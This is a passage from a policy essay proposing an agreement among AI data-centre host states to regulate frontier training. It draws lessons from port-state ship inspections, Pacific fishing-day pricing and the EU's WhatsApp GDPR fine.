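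But B has a reason to cheat. If both hosts impose a burden of 6, the company builds in A at a total cost of 106, and B gets nothing. If B quietly cut its burden to 3, the company would pay 105 there and choose B. A would then have to cut its own burden to 5 to compete. B will keep to the agreement only if it wants the safety rule for its own sake, gets something in return or expects the others to catch it cheating.

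### Port inspections under the Paris Memorandum

The country whose flag a ship flies, called the flag state, has the main responsibility for the ship's safety. But owners can choose from many flags, and some flag states check very little. A port state, the country whose port a ship enters, is in much the same position as the host of a data centre, because the ship is foreign-owned but within its territory.

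In 1978 several West European maritime authorities agreed to check living and working conditions on foreign ships. Just as their agreement was about to take effect, the supertanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and caused a massive oil spill. After a public outcry, fourteen countries signed a broader agreement in January 1982, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), which also covered safety and pollution, according to the organisation that runs it. The Paris MoU now has 27 active members, including Norway, Britain and Canada. Russia has been suspended since 2022.

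The Memorandum's members enforce existing treaties on matters such as ship construction, pollution and crews' working conditions, and the Memorandum created no new safety standards. Each member applies only the treaties that its own state has joined. States that host AI data centres would have a harder start, because they have no comparable set of treaties on frontier training to enforce.

The members also apply these treaties to ships whose flag state never joined them. The *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 2019) requires that such ships get "no more favourable treatment" than others. Since they lack the usual certificates, inspectors examine them more closely. If a ship falls short, the port state must restrict it enough to ensure a comparable level of safety. The original agreement, published in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad*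 (1982), already contained the clause.

Lo Piccolo's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* explains that the clause protects ships registered in ratifying countries against a competitive disadvantage. Without it, an owner could save money by choosing a flag state that had joined fewer treaties. The United States, for example, has not ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, which sets minimum conditions for crews, but under the clause European inspectors can still apply the convention's standards to American ships in their ports.

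Port authorities in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding inspected American-flagged ships 139 times from 2023 to 2025 and detained one, although the United States is only an observer at the organisation's meetings. States that host data centres could likewise use their territorial jurisdiction to apply a training rule to American developers operating there, without the consent of the United States and without claiming any power over training in the United States.

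### How port states enforce the rules

Members enter their inspection results in a shared database every day, so an inspector in Rotterdam can see what a colleague in Lisbon found. The database gives each ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, management company and past inspections. An inspection becomes mandatory six months after the last one for a high-risk ship and after 36 months for a low-risk ship.

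If inspectors find a clearly hazardous defect, the authority normally detains the ship until the owner removes the hazard. The owner has to pay for the inspection and can appeal, but the ship stays detained during the appeal. A host state would need a similar rule for AI, because otherwise a developer could finish a training run before a court ruled on the stop order.

The Memorandum recommends banning a ship from every port in the region if its flag state performs poorly and it has been detained more than twice within two or three years. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second 12 months. A third lasts at least 24 months and is lifted only if the ship meets strict conditions. Another detention after that excludes the ship permanently. A ban by a single country would achieve much less, because the ship could unload in a neighbouring country's port.

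The organisation also ranks flag states by their ships' records over three years. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey list and 10 on the black list. Of 138 inspections of ships under Cameroon's flag, 44 ended in detention, while none of the 299 inspections of ships under the Cayman Islands' flag did. A poor ranking can mean more frequent inspections for a country's ships, so flag states have a reason to improve their supervision.

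### What the inspections have achieved

In 2025 the members carried out 16,474 inspections and found defects in 60 percent of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18 percent of inspections, and issued 19 bans.

Detentions fell from 1,250 in 2007 to 566 in 2018, according to Yang, Yang and Teixeira's *Comparative Analysis of the Impact of New Inspection Regime*. Part of the fall came about because members began inspecting low-risk ships less often under a new method introduced in 2011. But the share of inspections that ended in detention also fell, from 5.5 to 3.15 percent, even though inspectors were concentrating on riskier ships. Yang and colleagues credit the new method for this. The rate has since risen to around 4 percent, and the organisation has found no single area of non-compliance that explains the increase.

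Studies that follow ships over time give better evidence. Yang and colleagues cite one based on 4,080 observations from Sweden, which found that ships had 63 percent fewer reported defects at their next inspection. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, used data on more than half a million ship arrivals to study inspections in the United States and Australia. They estimated that a port inspection saved $70,000 to $190,000 on average by reducing the risk of losing the ship. Neither country belongs to the Paris agreement, but both run similar inspections.

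The number of detentions is a poor measure of danger, however. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019) found very little correlation between a ship's risk of detention and its risk of a serious incident. Research reported by TradeWinds showed that more than 70 percent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. The pandemic explains some of this, since inspections in the Paris region fell from almost 18,000 in 2019 to about 13,200 in 2020. An AI authority could likewise find many late notices and missing records but overlook the models most likely to cause harm.

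### Uneven inspections and ships that stay away

Members also apply the common rules differently. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) examined 32,206 inspections by 25 European states in 2014 and 2015. Two states detained no ships, while another detained 11.8 percent of those it inspected.

The differences remained after adjusting for the type of inspection and the ships' type, age and flag. On these estimates, the strictest state was about 11 percentage points more likely than the most lenient to detain a similar ship. Such gaps encourage "port-shopping", in which operators choose ports with less demanding inspectors. Lenient inspection in shipping is equivalent to host B quietly reducing its burden.

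The Memorandum is not legally binding, but the European Union made its provisions mandatory for member states through a 2009 directive. The study covers a later period, so binding law did not remove the differences.

Staffing may explain some of them. One state had 2 inspectors and another had 120. Inspectors working alone detained 1.7 percent of ships, compared with 13.8 percent for teams of three or more. Graziano and colleagues caution that the cause could run the other way, for example if authorities send larger teams to ships they already suspect. Still, a host with two AI experts could miss violations that a larger authority would find, even if it wanted to enforce the agreement.

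Some owners avoid the inspectors. Yang and colleagues note that some banned ships move to other regions. Other ships pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so the regular inspections do not cover them. The organisation also worries about false flags and fraudulent certificates.

Members have responded partly by leaving ships fewer alternative ports. Montenegro joined in July 2023, which extended the system along the Adriatic coast. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), ships with cargo for mainland Europe now have "virtually no choice" but to unload it in a member's port. Similar agreements in other regions make it harder for a banned ship to find a lax port further away. Members of the Asia-Pacific agreement carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in its history, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the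 Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

### Fishing days in the Pacific

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA) show how small states can raise the price of access to their territory. The eight members are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Each has exclusive fishing rights up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign fleets want to fish there for skipjack, the species in much of the world's canned tuna. If each state negotiated alone, a fleet that disliked one state's price could go to a neighbour.

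The members therefore sell access through a common vessel day scheme. They limit the total days that purse seiners (ships that encircle fish with large nets) may fish in their waters, and divide the days among themselves. Each member sells its days to foreign fleets at or above a common minimum price. PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) states the aim of helping members maximise their net economic returns from the sustainable use of tuna.

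The PNA countries raised the minimum price of a fishing day from $6,000 to $8,000 from 2015. RNZ's *PNA countries agree to crank up fees* reported that they controlled more than half of the world's skipjack supply and had told the American industry that the $63 million a year it had agreed to pay was not enough. Acting together, the islands later got better terms from the much more powerful United States, in a one-year deal that gave them higher fees for fewer fishing days, according to the industry news service Saving Seafood.

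The members also capped fishing at about 45,000 days a year for 2015 and 2016. At the minimum price, those days would bring in $360 million a year. In April 2016 the members voted unanimously to keep the scheme, which they said had raised their revenue by more than 500 percent in six years (Saving Seafood, *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme*, 2016). Changes in the price of tuna and in demand for fishing days probably contributed to the increase.

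Each member can still be tempted to undercut the others. Suppose a fleet plans to buy 1,000 days from one member at $8,000 each. A neighbour with unsold days could offer the fleet 1,000 of its own at $7,500 each and earn $7.5 million, while the first member would lose an $8 million sale. If the first member then cut its own price, the common minimum would soon have little effect.

The limit on fishing days gives members less reason to undercut each other. A member that can sell all its days for $8,000 each gains nothing by charging less, and one that does charge less can sell only the days it has. Hosts of AI data centres have no such quota, but a shortage of electricity has a similar effect. Norway could not take every data centre that left Britain or Germany, because its grid has too little spare capacity.

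Fleets can also fish on the high seas, where no coastal state sells access. Preliminary PNA figures for June 2025 show that fishing intensity fell by 2 percent in national zones and rose by 20 percent on the high seas. One month's figures are weak evidence, since fleets move with the fish. To discourage fishing there, the members have made some licences conditional on staying out of certain high-seas areas, so fleets that need the members' waters cannot fish the high seas freely.

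A host could similarly rent chips only to developers that safety-test all their most capable models, including those they train in the United States. The approach would work only with developers that needed the host's chips badly enough to accept this condition.

Every member of the fishing agreement also earns more when the fishing fee rises. A safety rule brings the host state no such income, so a government that cares mainly about revenue would have much less reason to stay in an AI agreement.

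### Ireland and the WhatsApp fine

States that share a rule need a way to correct a host that enforces it too weakly, and the European Union has a procedure for this in data protection. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one lead regulator, in the country of its main EU establishment. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads on many of the most important cases.

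Ireland also benefits from these companies' jobs and taxes, which gives it a reason not to drive them away. *Record €225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, refers to a long-held view in Europe that Ireland is too lenient.

In December 2018 the Irish regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook, had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC hits WhatsApp with record GDPR fine* (2021). Two years later the regulator sent other European regulators a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight of them objected, including those in France, Germany and the Netherlands, according to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*.

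The regulators could not agree, so on 3 June 2021 Ireland referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. On 28 July the board issued a binding decision requiring Ireland to reassess and increase the fine, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. In September Ireland announced a fine of €225 million, at least four and a half times the amount in its draft.

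The board also added a finding that WhatsApp had breached the GDPR's general principle of transparency. That breach alone accounted for €90 million of the fine, according to Pinsent Masons. WhatsApp got three months to comply instead of six. The company called the fine "entirely disproportionate" and said it would appeal (Humphries, 2021, *Irish data privacy watchdog fines WhatsApp 225 million euros*).

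The WhatsApp case shows that partners can make a host impose a much heavier penalty than it had planned. Ireland's low draft fine does not prove that it wanted to protect WhatsApp, since the regulators also disagreed about the law. A small host can also fine an American company heavily without such pressure. Humphries reports that two months before Ireland fined WhatsApp, Luxembourg fined Amazon the equivalent of $886.6 million, more than three times as much.

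They could do so because EU law required Ireland to follow the board's decision. The members of the Paris agreement share information and criticise each other's inspections, but no joint body can order one of them to detain a ship. Norway, the United Arab Emirates and other possible AI hosts have no common institution like the European board and would have to agree to create one.

The procedure was also slow. Ireland took about two years to produce the draft, and the whole case lasted two years and nine months. The board's part took only 55 days, but even that would be too long for reviewing a training run. In 55 days, the 70,000-chip site in the earlier examples could perform 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP. An AI authority's partners would therefore have to review a case much faster, or the host would have to pause the run during the review.

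Partners also find it harder to correct a host that does nothing than one that proposes a weak penalty. In urgent cases, the GDPR lets other regulators take temporary measures on their own territory, which can help when a company has users in several countries. But if a dangerous training run takes place entirely in one host state, the other states have no machines on their own territory to stop.

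### Why training is easier to move

A ship with cargo for Rotterdam has to unload in or near Rotterdam, a fleet has to catch tuna where the tuna are, and WhatsApp has to follow European rules if it wants European users. Each would lose its cargo, catch or users by leaving. An AI developer, however, can train a model in another country and get the same weights.

In the pooling example, the company was still choosing where to build. For a company that could move its training to an existing American data centre, the ceiling might be close to zero, even if every foreign host had joined the agreement.

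Ships that avoid European inspectors still face inspection in American ports, which makes those ports less of a refuge for unsafe ships. The United States Coast Guard inspects foreign ships under its own programme. It carried out 8,999 safety examinations in 2025, with a detention rate of 0.85 percent, according to its *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). That rate is much lower than in the Paris Memorandum region.

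The United States has an interest in these inspections because an unsafe foreign ship can pollute its coast or block its harbours. The American government does not inspect frontier training runs as the Coast Guard inspects ships. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and stricter rules could slow them down in competition with China.

The United States would not have to join a host-state agreement to make it more effective. If it introduced its own safety rule that cost companies 4, the American site in the example would cost 110. Hosts A and B could then impose a burden of up to 10 instead of 6. Companies with American data centres would also have less to gain by moving their training home.

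## What a host-state agreement would contain and who might join

Middle powers that wanted to jointly regulate frontier training would have no finished plan to copy. Researchers have proposed trade sanctions, a bargain between the United States and China, and contracts that exchange data centres for access to AI models. None of these proposals relies mainly on a host state's legal authority over training on its territory.

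### What researchers have proposed

One proposed treaty would unite middle powers to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of their AI services. They would jointly impose sanctions and then embargoes on any country that pursued dangerous research, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. India and the European Union could probably meet both thresholds between them, although they host only a small part of the world's AI compute. The location of data centres would matter little because the treaty would exert pressure through trade.

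*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above a lower one, such as 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than about 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The two leading states could admit others with "specific leverage over AI development" to the agreement's council. A country with very large data centres might qualify, but its main task would be to help find the chips and put them under monitoring.

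Any such treaty needs the cooperation of the countries where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes getting commitments from all of them as an open problem, because a host could misuse its compute or rent it to a member that wanted to cheat. One suggestion is to use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. Host governments and cloud companies would also probably notice a violation sooner than international inspectors. An agreement among hosts could therefore be useful as part of a larger treaty, even if it achieved little alone.

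The coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend comes closest to a host-state agreement. They expect countries that provide training infrastructure to have a substantial say in which safety evaluations developers must carry out. Members could recognise each other's safety tests and adopt common transparency rules. But the coalition would be a loose, American-led network meant mainly to help democracies build faster than authoritarian states. The comparison with OPEC depends on hosts being able to credibly threaten to take compute offline, yet the proposal includes no joint procedure for taking it offline.

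*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses another US-led partnership, in which allies would pool money for frontier computing infrastructure. Members would then have influence as investors, wherever the infrastructure was located.

Other researchers look for leverage elsewhere in the supply chain. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths, such as France, Israel, the United States and Sweden, whose companies make different parts of optical chips. Forethought suggests that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns against using supplies as leverage because this would invite a confrontation. Supply-chain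 strategies suit Japan or the Netherlands much better than Norway, which mainly has land and electricity to offer.

American analysts see the leverage of host states as a risk. Brookings warned in August 2026 that hosts could acquire "structural leverage" over American decisions if much of the US AI industry depended on foreign sites, and that leaving those sites would be costly. A country that houses compute also gains influence over safety rules and over who can use the chips, according to the AI news site Transformer. Brookings is now studying what kinds of work American companies should do in each country. If the US government concluded that frontier training belonged at home, foreign hosts might be left with only inference. A host-state agreement announced before companies had built much abroad could make that outcome more likely.

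### Trading compute for access

A group of middle powers could try to build a frontier model without American companies, but this might cost $500 billion over four years, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast. He advises most countries instead to host data centres from which American developers can serve their customers, in return for guaranteed access to the developers' best models. A good offer would be a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years, in exchange for the same access that American customers get.

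Leicht does not think either the UAE or Norway obtained such a guarantee. The UAE "couldn't ask for much" because persuading the American government to allow the chip exports was already difficult. Stargate Norway had "the beginnings" of an exchange, but the parties negotiated it before guaranteed access seemed urgent. Leicht also considers most Stargate projects too limited to supply a whole economy with AI.

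Leicht prefers contracts with developers to agreements with the American government, which may add unrelated demands. In December 2025, for example, the United States brought up food safety standards in talks on a technology deal with Britain. A developer with chips in a country would also have a reason to lobby the American government on that country's behalf.

However, a developer cannot promise access against the will of its own government. In June 2026 an American export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Leicht argues that foreign customers did not fall behind American ones, because Americans lost access to Fable too. That is true of this case, but foreign customers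 would fall behind if a company could apply such a directive to foreigners alone.

Such a deal also leaves the host less room to enforce a safety treaty. If a government ordered its tenant to halt a training run for 14 days, the tenant might call this a breach of contract and suspend the access guarantee. It would also have less reason to lobby for the country in Washington. Leicht describes three risks for countries that import AI: higher prices, reduced supply and a complete cut-off. A tenant could threaten any of these, and the threat would become more serious as the country's hospitals, companies and government offices came to depend on the models.

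A contract could reduce the conflict by letting the developer keep serving customers during a halt in training and by stating that a lawful safety order does not end the access guarantee. The developer would probably want something in return, such as a faster grid connection.

Leicht's exchange also has a problem that no contract would solve. It is designed to relieve developers' shortage of inference capacity, so if it succeeds, middle powers will host a larger share of the world's compute but not necessarily more training. They could still make safety testing a condition of using the inference sites, but enforcing that condition would put at risk the access they built the data centres to obtain.

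### An illustrative agreement

The following terms are an illustration of what several hosts could sign, and the numbers are only examples.

1. Covered sites. The agreement applies to every data centre with at least 3 megawatts of power for AI chips, whoever owns it. At the speed in the earlier 70,000-chip example, a site of just under 4 megawatts could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Smaller sites count together if one tenant uses them for the same model.
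2. Common duties. Developers give notice of any training run that brings a model above 10^25 FLOP, including compute they have already used in other countries. Leading developers also test their models and report serious incidents within 24 hours. Each member gives an authority the power to stop a run for 14 days, and to extend the order if it gives reasons.
3. Shared inspectors and records. Any member can call on a joint team of inspectors. A common register lists the notified runs. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a model in Norway and another 3 × 10^25 in Malaysia, Malaysian officials could see the total of 1.1 × 10^26.
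4. Mutual recognition of audits. If one member accepts a safety test, the others accept it too, unless the developer has trained the model further since then. The joint team approves the auditors, so that developers cannot simply choose the most lenient country.
5. Response to a breach. If the evidence is unclear, the host asks for an explanation, then carries out an inspection, and orders a pause only if doubts remain. If a developer defies a stop order or hides a run, no member rents it new capacity for six months.
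6. Response to retaliation. Members compensate a state that suffers trade penalties for enforcing the agreement, and they do not take over the data centre projects it loses.
7. No undercutting. Members may compete on electricity prices, taxes and construction speed, but may not waive a safety duty to win a project. They publish the safety terms of every permit and investment contract.
8. No digital-embassy exemptions. Foreign law may protect customers' data, but the host's safety law governs frontier training everywhere on its territory. Members have two years to renegotiate existing agreements.
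9. Entry into force. The agreement takes effect once its members host half of the AI compute outside the United States and China.

Half of that compute would be about 5.5 percent of the world total on the 2025 figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, or about 9 percent on Epoch AI's estimate of new compute since 2022. Unlike a condition based on GDP, one based on compute would prevent the agreement from taking effect without the most important hosts.

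The main benefit to developers would be the mutual recognition of audits. A developer using sites in four member countries could do one set of tests instead of four. This saving would partly offset the cost of the other duties, and a host outside the agreement could not offer it.

The compensation clause would fail if the United States imposed duties on every member at once. If only one of ten members faced duties of $1 billion a year, the other nine could cover half of the cost for about $56 million each. But if all ten faced similar duties, each would have losses of its own and none could help the others.

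The American government could also put pressure on members by means other than tariffs. Brookings expects that a middle-power coalition could face licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. It recommends that members keep stocks of chips and make their software easy to move between suppliers. If a 200-megawatt data centre replaced a fifth of its chips every year, a one-year stock would cost its owner about $1.2 billion, and the chips would become outdated in storage.

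The ban on digital-embassy exemptions would probably be hardest for the Gulf states. Saudi Arabia would have to change its draft hub law, and the UAE would have to limit what G42 could promise to foreign governments. A host that had already signed a treaty with a guest country would normally need that country's consent to change it.

### Possible members

The table compares ten possible members. The last column is a judgment based on what their governments have done so far.

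| Possible member | AI compute | Legal capacity | Likely attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE, not confirmed as running; 5 gigawatts planned | State-owned utilities, so it can act quickly | Unlikely to defy the United States |
| Saudi Arabia | American approval for up to 35,000 GB300 chips | Draft law would put some sites under foreign law | Uses legal exemptions to attract companies |
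| Norway | 42 megawatts at one site; 100 megawatts under construction in Narvik | Registration and customer records; licences under discussion | Open to reporting rules, mainly because of electricity |
| United Kingdom | Significant, but partly outside its control | Expert testers, but no binding duty on developers to evaluate models | Wants an international agreement |
| EU states | Less than 5 percent of the world total | AI Act, which excludes development before release | Willing to regulate, but compete for data centres |
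| Japan | 27,500 advanced Nvidia chips planned for one project | No binding duty on developers to evaluate models | Works within American initiatives |
| South Korea | No major AI chip site publicly known in June 2026 | No binding duty on developers to evaluate models | Works within American initiatives |
| India | 2 gigawatts under discussion with the UAE | No binding duty on developers to evaluate models | Offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday |
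| Malaysia | Campus of up to 473 megawatts in Johor Bahru | Authority over the site, but unclear rules for developers | Unclear; hosts American and Chinese companies |
| Canada | Hydropower for new sites | No binding duty on developers to evaluate models | Interested in a coalition, but accepts American leadership |

The information on duties to evaluate models comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which examined laws, guidance and strategies up to July 2026. It covers all the possible members in the table except Norway, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law. The European Union was the only jurisdiction that required developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public bodies that evaluated AI lacked the power to act on their findings.

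A host state can attach conditions to a data centre's licence even when the developer is based in California. This gives a country without a leading developer a way to regulate the creation of a model, which Schwab and colleagues assume it cannot do. Most of the possible members would need new laws to impose such conditions, and only Norway is known to be considering a licence for data centres.

The countries that seem most interested in AI safety host relatively little compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana. The Malaysian campus in Johor Bahru should have more than eleven times as much as the CoreWeave site in Norway. If only Britain, Canada, Norway and the European Union joined an agreement, developers could therefore use the Malaysian campus instead.

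India could become another alternative. In the Carnegie team's model, it would rise from fifth to second place among ten countries if companies could build there a year faster. So although Malaysia and India have shown less interest in regulating developers than Japan or South Korea, they may matter more to the agreement. Malaysia also hosts Chinese operators, so its membership would make it harder for the United States to claim that the rules were aimed only at Americans.

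The UAE and Saudi Arabia would not necessarily want the same terms. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that their AI partnerships with the United States differ significantly in how much operational control the Americans have and how much sovereignty the host keeps. One state might be able to impose an obligation on a domestic company, while the other would need American cooperation to impose the same obligation.

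Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all signed Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which tells governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target is a Chinese-led AI organisation, but it does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a host-state agreement. It is not known whether the State Department sent the letter.

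Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called on middle powers to work together. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney demanded a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the bargaining power. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. At the G7 summit that week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

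### The Manchester Compact

Britain has gone further than the other possible members in seeking an international agreement. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to broker a global deal during the country's G20 presidency in 2027, as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November Burnham set out four "guardrails" for what the government calls the Manchester Compact:

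- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions data centres only in connection with a British cybersecurity bill that would bring them under stricter rules. None of the guardrails mentions them. The announcement also does not specify who would have the power to intervene if a model went wrong. One answer is a host-state agreement, under which the authority where the machines are located could issue a stop order.

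The G20 is an awkward place to negotiate such an agreement. It decides by consensus, so the United States could block any text that threatened its companies. Norway, the UAE and Malaysia are not members. Britain could use the Compact to agree on principles and then negotiate with the main hosts separately.

Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. That expertise could be more useful to a small host than the principles themselves. The institute could help train the joint inspectors, and Norway would not have to find enough specialists to test frontier models by itself.

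### Transparency without the power to halt

A more modest agreement would keep the register, advance notice, incident reports and shared records, but leave out stop orders and joint penalties. It would be much more likely to attract members, mainly because these duties would burden companies so little that few would probably move their training to the United States to avoid them.

Some developers have asked for common standards themselves. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). The United States opposes multilateral agreements that could weaken its industrial advantage, but would find it harder to present a reporting duty as a serious threat. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers are individually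 too weak to write binding treaties for frontier laboratories, but could build the machinery that makes such treaties work.

Critics could reply that companies would accept these rules because the rules would change almost nothing. If a host received notice of a dangerous training run but had no power to halt it, it could only warn other governments or ask the developer to stop. Most frontier training would also remain in the United States, where the agreement could not require anyone to report it.

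A developer can also satisfy many transparency rules without making its model safer. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that companies can write fuller risk reports for one market and use the same model everywhere, since documents are cheap to change. They also cite a contrary view that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a developer may find it cheaper to follow them worldwide than to make a separate model for Europe. If this is right, even a modest agreement should include safety testing and a duty to correct serious problems.

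Shared records would be most valuable in an emergency. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, expect meaningful global coordination on AI to become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only if governments have existing institutions to build on. If a model trained partly in Norway and partly in Malaysia broke into foreign computer networks, officials could use a common register to find out within hours who had trained it and which sites might hold copies of its weights. Without a register, identifying the tenant might take days.

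Members would still need the legal power to act on that information. They could create this power in their own laws even if the first agreement did not require stop orders. Norway, for example, could include it in the licensing scheme its Parliament is considering.
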